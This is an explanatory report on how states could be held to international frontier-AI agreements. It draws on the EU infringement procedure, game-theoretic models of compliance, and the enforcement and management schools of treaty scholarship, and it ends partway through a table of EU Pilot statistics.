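# Holding states to international AI agreements: what the enforcement of EU law shows

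## State compliance, the EU infringement procedure and the AI agreements so far

State compliance means that a state does what an international agreement requires of it. Governments sign agreements on trade, pollution, weapons and human rights, and some later fail to carry them out. In recent years they have also begun to draft common rules for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If such rules ever limit what a country's laboratories may build, the other signatories will want to know what happens when that country breaks them. The European Union has more experience of this problem than any other group of states. For over sixty years its institutions have taken member governments to court for breaking EU law, and they have published much of the record.

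### Agreements without police

States have no equivalent of the bailiffs and police who enforce court orders against individuals. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI models, both have this veto.

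That leaves the other parties to respond themselves. They can publicise the breach, restrict trade or withhold aid. The law of treaties also lets them suspend an agreement towards a party that has seriously broken it. Suspension works for a trade deal, where each side can take back the concession it gave, but it is a poor remedy for a safety agreement, because if one country trains a dangerous model in breach of a common limit, its neighbours gain little safety by training one too.

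### Three kinds of breach

Some states break an agreement because they lack the money, the staff or the control over their own regions to comply. *Enforcing EU law* (2024), a special report by the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, describes governments that kept breaching EU law for years after their first fine. The European Commission attributed this to rulings that covered many separate faults, which took new infrastructure or heavy investment to fix. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a government promises to test frontier models but employs nobody able to test them.

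Other states pass the required law and report it as implemented, but their officials do not apply it. The European Court of Auditors gives the example of a national law that requires a permit before an activity starts, as an EU directive demands, and an authority that lets a business go ahead without one. A government would be doing the same if it required its AI companies to run safety tests and then accepted whatever its favourite company submitted.

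Other states refuse openly, either by announcing that they will not comply or by leaving the agreement, as North Korea did in 2003 when it declared its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Open refusal and quietly doing less than an agreement requires both count as defection, which means breaking an agreement by choice because the state benefits from breaking it. A state that is unable to comply is not defecting.

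Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these is happening. A government that has decided not to comply has good reason to blame a lack of money or a slow parliament, and if nobody checks a permit, the inspector may have been bribed or there may be no inspector. The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. Money and expertise can help a state that is unable to comply, and inspections can catch one that is hiding something. Neither helps much when a government openly refuses to comply. The other parties can then only make the consequences of refusing worse or accept the refusal.

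Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which is whether an agreement achieves its purpose. Suppose states agree to cap the compute (the specialised chips and processing power) used in any single training run, and all of them respect the cap. If researchers meanwhile learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the agreement fails to protect people despite full compliance.

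### The EU infringement procedure

The EU's 27 member states remain sovereign but have agreed to obey law that they make together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes that law and oversees how governments apply it. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what it means. Some EU law, such as a regulation, applies automatically in every member state. A directive sets out a result that each state must write into national law, a step called transposition, by a deadline that is usually two years after adoption. The infringement procedure is how the Commission pursues a state that has broken any of these rules.

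The EU infringement procedure starts with detection. Every government must notify the Commission of the national laws that transpose a directive and explain how they do so. Commission staff then check whether national law covers each obligation in each article and whether its content conforms to the directive. The Commission does not need to investigate a missed deadline. According to the European Court of Auditors, 20,076 transposition deadlines fell due between 2012 and 2023, governments missed 5,902 of them, and the Commission opened a case over each one by default.

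Failure to apply a law properly is much harder to detect than failure to pass one. The Commission learns of it from its own studies, the press, questions in the European Parliament and complaints. Citizens, firms and interest groups sent in 42,954 complaints over those twelve years, and the Commission pursued 4,621. It closed most of the others because the complainant could not establish a breach or had supplied too little information. Even so, the EU depends heavily on outsiders to notice lapses that governments leave out of their own reports.

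The Commission can raise a matter informally with the government concerned, through a dialogue called EU Pilot, before it opens a formal case. It set up EU Pilot in 2008, used it systematically until 2017, and now uses it only where it expects the dialogue to be useful. About three in four of the dialogues closed between 2012 and 2023 ended with the state complying, without a formal case.

The formal procedure has three stages. First, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice, in which it sets out the suspected breach and asks the government for its observations, usually within two months. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it sends a reasoned opinion, in which it formally finds that the state has broken EU law, explains why and sets a deadline for complying. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice under Article 258 of the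 Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Many disputes never get that far. In 2013, for example, people complained that Cyprus would not register stretch limousines for public use. Informal dialogue did not settle the matter, so the Commission sent a letter of formal notice in February 2014, and Cyprus passed a law a year later.

If a case reaches the Court, the decision passes from the Commission to the judges. A judgment against the state declares that it has broken EU law but does not annul or replace the national rule. The state remains responsible for correcting the breach.

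A government that ignores the judgment faces a second case, under Article 260(2) TFEU. The Commission sends a new letter of formal notice, considers the reply and, if the breach persists, takes the state back to Court and proposes a fine. The fine can be a lump sum for past conduct, a penalty payment charged per day or other period until the breach ends, or both. The Commission calculates its proposal by a set method, but the Court sets the amount and may depart from the proposal. Governments gave the Court this power in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Before that, the Court could only issue another judgment against a state that had ignored the first.

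Article 260(3), which the Lisbon Treaty added in 2009, applies when a state has failed to notify any measures transposing a directive. It lets the Commission ask for a fine the first time it refers the case to the Court, so the state can be fined after one judgment instead of two. The Court may not impose more than the Commission proposes. Since a 2019 judgment against Belgium, the Commission has also treated a notification without an adequate explanation as no notification. This faster procedure covers only failures to notify, which are the easiest breaches to detect. If a state notifies a flawless law but then neglects it, the Commission must first win a judgment against the state, and can propose a fine only if the state ignores that judgment.

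Member governments do not vote at any stage. A department of the Commission prepares the file, the Commission decides whether to open, escalate or close the case, and the Court decides whether there is a breach and sets any financial penalty. One member state can also sue another under Article 259, but governments rarely do.

The Commission is also not obliged to open a case. The European Court of Auditors describes its discretion over whether to do so as "near absolute", in substance and in procedure, and cites Court of Justice rulings that support this. In one of them, the Star Fruit judgment of 1989, a Belgian banana trader failed to make the Commission act against France. The Commission can also close a case at any time, even if the state has fixed only part of the breach or none of it. There are too many breaches to pursue them all, and since 2017 the Commission's stated policy has been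 to concentrate on the serious ones. This discretion also allows forbearance, the deliberate under-enforcement of rules by an authority that could enforce them.

Most infringement cases end early. The Commission opened 9,051 cases between 2012 and 2023 and had closed 7,653 of them by the end of 2023. The table uses figures from the European Court of Auditors to show how far through the procedure the closed cases had gone.

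| Last stage before closure | Missed transposition deadlines | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 4,185 | 1,460 |
| Reasoned opinion | 1,150 | 593 |
| First referral to the Court | 89 | 76 |
| First judgment | 9 | 78 |
| New letter after the judgment | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 5,433 | 2,220 |

Only 265 of the closed cases, or 3.5 per cent, reached the Court. This low rate overstates how well the procedure works without litigation, partly because seven in ten of the closed cases concerned a missed deadline, which a government can usually fix by passing a law and reporting it. Fewer than 2 per cent of those cases went to Court, against 7.5 per cent of the rest. The Commission may also close a case while the breach continues.

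### AI agreements and proposals in December 2026

No agreement on frontier AI has an enforcement procedure like the EU's. The texts and proposals so far range from a treaty not yet in force to an idea that one government is putting to others.

| Text | Date | Who is behind it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not yet in force |
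| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the Commission's president | Political statement |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25–26 September 2026 | United States, China | Parallel announcements |
| Paris declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | Political declaration |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November 2026 | United Kingdom | Proposal |

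The Framework Convention is the only treaty among them. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. Signing a treaty mostly signals intent, and a state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification by late October 2026, the EU's on 15 May. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

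Even once in force, the Convention would cover little of what worries governments about frontier AI. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Among other things, they must assess risks and give people a way to complain about decisions an AI system has made about them. According to the Council of Europe, parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. The treaty also does not cover national defence, or research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that is still training a model could therefore fall outside it. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other measures. Norway has chosen to apply them directly, while the EU has declared that it will apply them through its AI Act.

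A Conference of the Parties, made up of the governments' own representatives, monitors compliance with the Convention and issues findings and recommendations. Countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland or Japan, would answer only to the Conference. EU countries would face stronger enforcement because agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states. Once the Convention is in force, the Commission could use the infringement procedure against a member state that broke it, at least in areas where the EU has the power to act.

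*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, is more recent and deals more directly with frontier AI, but it is not binding. Its signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Verification lets parties check that others are keeping an agreement, and it is the main difference between a promise and a rule that others can rely on. The leaders ask states only to consider building it. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by the day after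 the call's release, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

Britain, France and Japan did sign the declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron brokered in Paris seven weeks later. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed, as did companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the full text that the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to early warning of serious incidents. The most concrete promise is that developers are to have a way to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

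Much of the rest leaves each government to judge its own compliance. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but competent national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a government with lax ones could still keep the promise. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and the parties will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not join, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

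The Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026 as a centrepiece of the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, is to propose standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, so the Compact could have a reach that the Paris text lacks. But G20 declarations are political commitments, and Burnham is still asking other governments for support.

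Washington and Beijing have so far preferred to deal with each other directly. They agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former American officials whom Chow interviewed valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and weak points, which is not much of a reason to accept limits. In September, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, and the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the deep mistrust surrounding that plan, including accusations of AI theft.

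Days later, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements side by side. They match almost clause for clause, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due in November, and in the middle of that month EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As announced, the arrangement does not limit what either country may build. Its one practical duty would be to warn the other side, and a government that kept quiet about an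 accident in one of its own laboratories would be hard to catch.

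## The case for enforcement: states comply when breaking the rules costs more

The international AI agreements signed so far ask so little of governments that few would gain much by breaking them. But a country that secretly exceeded a cap on training runs could end up with the strongest model in the world. Some political scientists and economists expect governments to weigh such a gain against what they would lose if others found out, and to comply only when the loss is larger. They favour enforcement, which means increasing the expected loss from a breach through monitoring, court rulings, fines, withheld benefits or retaliation.

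In the summary given in Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* (2002), the enforcement school treats signing and complying as separate decisions. It does not assume that governments sign in bad faith. A government may want the credit for signing without caring much about the rules, or it may later prefer to spend the money on something else.

### High compliance with shallow treaties

By the early 1990s a number of lawyers and political scientists had found that states keep most of their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that compliance depends mainly on management, meaning clearer rules, dialogue, money, expertise and time. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply without being punished, but rejected the conclusion that compliance depends mainly on management.

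They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that kept its music budget, and counts about the same small number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may simply have chosen easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

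Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty can bring larger joint gains, but it also makes cheating more profitable. In their example, two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. Each would like to keep its own tariff while the other opens its market. If they agree on a 5 per cent cut, either can deter cheating by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even a threat to end the deal permanently is too weak. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

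Arms control fits this pattern up to a point. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed both arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s required much more, and Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The treaties that abolished intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and cut strategic warheads in 1991 are counterexamples, because they required deep cuts and had no penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system behind the old arms race had ceased to exist. This explains the 1991 treaty better than the 1987 one, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

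A more general weakness of the depth argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so defenders of the argument can always call a well-kept treaty shallow. The EU allows a fairer test because it applies the same rule to states whose existing laws differ. Tallberg gives the example of the air pollution directives, which followed the German approach. Germany had little to change and complied without trouble, while Spain faced a costly overhaul of its system and its authorities refused to implement the directives.

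To create the single market, EU governments agreed to nearly 300 laws removing barriers to trade and movement, and the number of infringement cases doubled in the first half of the 1990s. Tallberg reads this as a sign that deeper commitments strengthened the temptation to shirk. He also warns that the EU was growing, the Commission was becoming more aggressive, and the new directives overloaded parliaments and ministries. That overload means the increase also fits the management view.

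Some agreements never come about because governments doubt that anyone could enforce them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over terms they expect everyone to break. He predicts that they will instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague texts for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which only asks states to explore verification, and the loosely worded Paris declaration fit this prediction. But governments that had not yet decided which limits they wanted would produce similar texts, so this does not prove that fear of cheating is the cause.

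### When compliance pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives the school's reasoning an exact form. Suppose two countries agree to limit AI training. A country gains *T* per year if it breaks the agreement while the other complies, *R* if both comply, and *P* if both break it. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by breaking the agreement alone, but both do better if both comply than if both break it (*T* > *R* > *P*). If they met only once, each would break the agreement. If they deal with each other year after year, each has to consider how the other will respond.

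Governments usually value a benefit now more than the same benefit later. The discount factor *d* measures this. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and a gain of 1 the year after is worth 0.81. A country that always complies therefore earns, in today's terms,

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Now suppose that it breaks the agreement, that the other country needs *k* years to discover this and respond, and that from then on both ignore the limit for good. The country earns *T* for *k* years and *P* in every later year, which is worth

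[T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ] / (1 − d)

Complying pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Fearon derives the same condition for continuous time and calls the delay the detection lag.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and 0.9 to the power *k* falls to 0.5 after about 6.6 years. If the other country responds after three years, the cheating country gains an extra 2 a year for three years, worth 5.4 today, and then loses 2 a year for ever, worth 14.6 today. If the response takes seven years, the gain is worth 10.4 and the loss 9.6, so the country is better off cheating. If *T* is 9, the response must come within about 2.7 years to deter cheating. The table shows the longest delay, in years, at which complying is still the better choice, with *R* = 3 and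 *P* = 1 throughout.

| Yearly gain from breaking the agreement alone (*T*) | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 21 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A trade dispute shows the effect of this delay. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) found them illegal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were to start in December 2003. The threat worked, but by then American steelmakers had been protected for more than a year, and Barrett suspects that this lag is why the United States broke the rules. In the EU,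 too, a state can usually expect years to pass between a breach and a fine.

Lopsided deals are fragile because the condition must hold for every party. Suppose that with *T* = 5 the two countries split the benefits of complying 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 3. The favoured country would still comply if the response took 13 years, but the other would cheat if it took more than 2.7. A country that expects to do well without an agreement, such as one confident of winning an unrestrained AI race, is also harder to keep in compliance. If *P* is 2 for that country instead of 1, the longest safe delay in the first example falls from 6.6 years to 3.8.

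Governments that value the future more have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, which can prevent one from being reached. In one of Fearon's examples, two governments that discount the future by 10 per cent a year take a year on average to settle in the slowest case. By the same formula, they would take two years at 5 per cent. Fearon sees this kind of holding out in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up an arms race indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its advantage for little in return.

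### A large first-mover gain

An AI agreement would be hard to keep if the first country to reach some level of capability gained far more than the rest. With *T* = 21 and *d* = 0.9, the others must respond within a year. Raising *T* to 101 cuts that to about ten weeks, less time than the EU usually gives a member state to answer two letters. In those ten weeks, governments would have to notice a forbidden training run, agree on what it was and act.

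Speed does not help if the gain is permanent. The model assumes that retaliation pushes the cheat down to *P*. If the cheat can keep more than *R* whatever the others do, the condition fails for every *k* and every *d*, and the other countries have to stop the breach before it succeeds. Fearon notes the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, so their threat to retaliate does little to deter it.

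Advocates of an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task, believe that it would bring a gain of this kind, because the first state to build it would have a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished. The winner might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could escape democratic checks.

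If governments accept this, *T* drops below *R*, because breaking the agreement alone is worse than mutual restraint. The right-hand side of the condition becomes negative, and complying is the better choice however slow the response is. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma: each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is holding back. Each state then needs proof of the other's restraint much more than it needs a way to punish. But this holds only for governments that take the dangers seriously. A government that expects to finish in secret and keep control of the system still has a strong incentive to cheat. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability. If progress is gradual, rivals can catch up with projects of their own, and the ordinary condition applies.

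The model also assumes that the others are certain to discover a breach after *k* years. Suppose instead that they have a fixed chance *q* of discovering it each year and respond the year after. Complying then pays if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

With *d* = 0.9 and *T* = 5, a one-in-nine chance per year of catching a breach is enough to deter it. The chance must rise to one in three when *T* = 9, and when *T* = 21 the other states must be certain to catch the breach within the year. Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a country. If the punishment is permanent, one false alarm ends a good agreement, so cautious governments will want milder penalties, which deter less.

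Countries can make up for slow detection by adding penalties from outside the agreement. If a trade embargo lowered *P* from 1 to −5, then with *T* = 9 and *d* = 0.9 the longest safe delay would rise from 2.7 to 8 years. But Barrett warns that more severe threats are usually less credible, partly because they hurt the countries that carry them out.

### Who bears the cost of punishment

In the example with *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the innocent country loses 2 a year by punishing a breach, as much as the guilty one does. Both would be better off if they forgave the breach and went back to complying, and a government that expects forgiveness has little to fear. Adding more countries creates a second problem, which economists call free-riding, because each would like the others to do the punishing. If ten countries could embargo an offender, each would keep its own trade by staying out and would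 still benefit if the other nine deterred the next breach.

Scholars of the management school cite these costs as a reason not to rely on enforcement. Downs and colleagues quote one of them, Ronald Mitchell, who argues that a single violation is often too small to justify a response, and that states that retaliate by breaking the treaty themselves also hurt those that kept it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce as a repeated game. Because countries are tempted to forgive violations, the only punishments that count in the model are ones they would not agree to drop. He found, in this model and a second one, that such treaties improve little on having no agreement when many countries share the resource.

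The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had both weaknesses. A country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But its next limit required its consent, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty. The other parties could also bar it from trading emission permits. Barrett doubts that they would have done so in important cases, because shutting out a big seller would raise prices for buyers, and shutting out a big buyer would hurt sellers.

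The enforcement school replies that governments can design punishments they will be willing to carry out. When the EU threatened its tariffs over steel, European shoppers stood to pay more for some American goods, but competing European producers stood to gain. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. Barrett finds this threat credible because the ban also stops production from moving to those countries. Another option is to make the offender comply for a time while the others do not, before cooperation resumes. The others then gain from the punishment and have no reason to cut it short. In an AI agreement, the offender would have to stop training while its rivals carried on, and a country strong enough to defy the agreement might well refuse.

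Governments can also leave enforcement to another body. Tallberg explains that EU states seldom sue each other because litigation is expensive and awkward, and the other state may retaliate. They prefer to let the Commission bring the case as a neutral prosecutor. Only 11 per cent of the cases the Commission opened between 1978 and 2000 reached the Court. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed fines in 21 cases, and the Court had to impose a fine in only one, over waste dumping in Crete. Tallberg took this as proof of a strong deterrent, but his figures stop in 2000, and some governments have since stayed in breach for years after being fined. He also argues that enforcement works best together with management.

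The members of the WTO chose to make punishment harder to block. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once in the agreement's history. Under the WTO's rules, authorisation is automatic unless every member votes against it. Downs and colleagues point out that governments accepted this in the same negotiations in which they made their deepest cuts in trade barriers. An AI agreement could go further with automatic suspension, in which a state loses benefits on a stated trigger unless the parties vote to stop it, so no state would have to act first.

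Governments may not want penalties that strong. According to Downs and colleagues, trade negotiators know they will sometimes face intense pressure at home to protect an industry, so they choose penalties that prevent constant cheating but leave room for an occasional breach. A government that thinks it may one day need to exceed an AI limit has the same reason to keep the penalties weak.

One way round this is to limit the agreement to a small club of states that will rarely need to break the rules. They can then agree on deeper commitments and enforce them. A small club suits frontier AI better than climate change, because few countries can build the most capable models. If the United States and China were the only parties, neither could leave the punishing to someone else, although both would still be tempted to forgive. A small club also leaves other countries free to build what its members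 have given up. Barrett argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and change what they do, and that strengthening one of these usually weakens another. Harsh penalties can keep countries out, or lead them to insist on limits so loose that nobody would ever be penalised.

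## The case for management: states comply when they are able to

Threats and penalties matter less if most governments mean to comply anyway. Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from that assumption in *On Compliance*, the best-known statement of the management school. They think governments seldom set out to break a treaty, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, from a lack of money, staff or expertise, or from the time it takes to change an economy or a legal system.

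### Why governments would comply without threats

Officials have little time to reconsider old commitments, so ministries tend to follow a treaty unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also helped write the treaty and tried to fit it to their interests. Before the talks on the ozone convention of 1985, the State Department had to clear the American position with nine other departments, agencies and councils. A breach also angers other governments more than the same act would without a treaty. If no treaty had limited missile defences, the United States would have answered a Soviet system with some military step of its own. The same system, built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, would have damaged relations as a whole. This last reason is close to the enforcement school's argument, since a hostile reaction is a penalty for breaking the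 rules.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states comply when they are able to, but do not claim to have proved it. They argue that nobody can count how often states keep their promises, because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it helps people who draft and run treaties. Downs and colleagues object that it may help less with a treaty that requires far more of governments than earlier ones did.

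### Where breaches come from

The test ban treaty of 1963 filled two or three pages, while the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons was the size of a telephone book. Longer texts leave less room for interpretation but create loopholes. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the ABM Treaty, so the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously but kept them secret. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests that were checked only against secret Soviet rules.

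Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing. A promise to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent is harder to keep, because the government has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and technical knowledge. Even rich states can fail to control private companies. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls meant to prevent such sales.

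Some treaties also need years to take effect, so a count of breaches in any one year can mislead. The European convention on air pollution began in 1979 as a general promise to cooperate. Its members agreed limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. On this view, the vague AI declarations of 2026 could develop into stricter agreements. Fearon's argument suggests instead that governments sign such texts because they doubt anyone could enforce stricter ones.

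### The trouble with sanctions

In their later book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, that governments rarely use the ones they have, and that these are "likely to be ineffective when used". Sanctions are costly to the countries that impose them and usually need a great power to lead. Great powers lead only occasionally, so some offenders are punished and others are not, which makes the punishment look arbitrary. When the United States used its own trade law to punish countries that broke world trade rules, many critics thought it was breaking the same rules.

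Chayes and Chayes would rather have other governments ask the offender for its reasons, in public and in private, and answer each one by clarifying the rule or offering help. Eventually the offender has no excuses left and must either comply or defy the treaty openly, which even powerful states dislike. Their main example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward, and this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow maintained for years that it tracked objects in space, but finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove it, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

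However, persuasion was combined with pressure. Washington had tied progress on new arms agreements to the radar. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Chayes and Chayes themselves reserve coercion for egregious cases.

Their account of oil tankers is better evidence for management. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water. They repeatedly tightened the limits, with little effect, because nobody could measure what a captain released at sea. In 1978 they required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with the oil. Port authorities could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

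### How the Commission helps governments comply

The European Commission starts helping states before a directive's deadline. For some directives it draws up an implementation plan, which identifies the likely difficulties and the support on offer. The Commission's *Monitoring the application of European Union law* (2024) describes its other support: written guidance, workshops on transposition, groups of national experts, and the Technical Support Instrument, a fund that pays for expertise in national administrations.

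The Commission aims to check the coverage of a government's new laws (the transposition check) within six months of the government reporting them, and their content (the conformity check) within 24 months. The European Court of Auditors sampled 291 deadlines for which governments had reported full transposition. For laws reported between 2017 and 2020, transposition checks took 13.1 months on average and conformity checks 25.8, down from 16.7 and 43.3 months in the five years before. The Commission skipped 17 conformity checks for lack of resources. It also hired outside contractors, partly because its staff lacked the necessary languages, and their checks took 36.6 months, compared with 23.8 months for checks done in-house. The Commission therefore has the same shortage of capacity that the management school finds in states.

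SOLVIT, a network of national offices, deals with individual problems in the single market, such as an authority's refusal to recognise a foreign professional qualification. The office in the complainant's country passes the case to its counterpart in the other country, which tries to persuade the authority to change its decision, normally within ten weeks, but cannot overrule it.

EU Pilot deals with the government as a whole. The Commission sends its question to a national contact point, and the state has ten weeks to answer. The Commission then has ten weeks to assess the answer before deciding whether to close the matter, ask for more information or open a formal case. It goes straight to the formal procedure when a state misses a transposition deadline or defies a judgment, and when a case is urgent.

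Boiret (2025), in *The rise and fall of the EU Pilot*, traces the scheme from 15 volunteer states in 2008 to all member states by mid-2012, when it became the normal first step. After the Commission stopped using it by default in 2017, the number of new dialogues fell by 77 per cent in a year. Critics suspect that the Commission also liked the scheme because it avoided antagonising governments.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, airlines were slow to refund passengers for cancelled flights, and national authorities did not make them pay. The Commission opened a dialogue with every member state, and the airlines cleared most of the backlog. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Commission opened dialogues with 26 states that had not submitted their emergency plans for gas supply, and closed 16 of these dialogues once the documents arrived.

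### What EU Pilot achieved

The Commission opened 7,236 dialogues between 2012 and 2023. The success rate was about 74 per cent overall and at least 64 per cent every year, but the dialogues became much slower. The table uses the European Court of Auditors' yearly averages.

| Year | Dialogues resolved | Total length (months) | State's time to reply (weeks) | Commission's time to assess (weeks) |
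|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 71% | 9.0 | 8.9 | 14.9 |
| 2014 | 74% | 12.1 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| 2016 | 72% | 15.5 | 9.2 | 27.3 |
| 2018 | 73% | 26.8 | 11.2 | 49.6 |
| 2020 | 64% | 34.9 | 9.9 | 62.4 |
| 2022 | 74% | 25.9 | 9.2 | 51.2 |
| 2023 | 81% | 28.4 | 9.3 | 64.1 |

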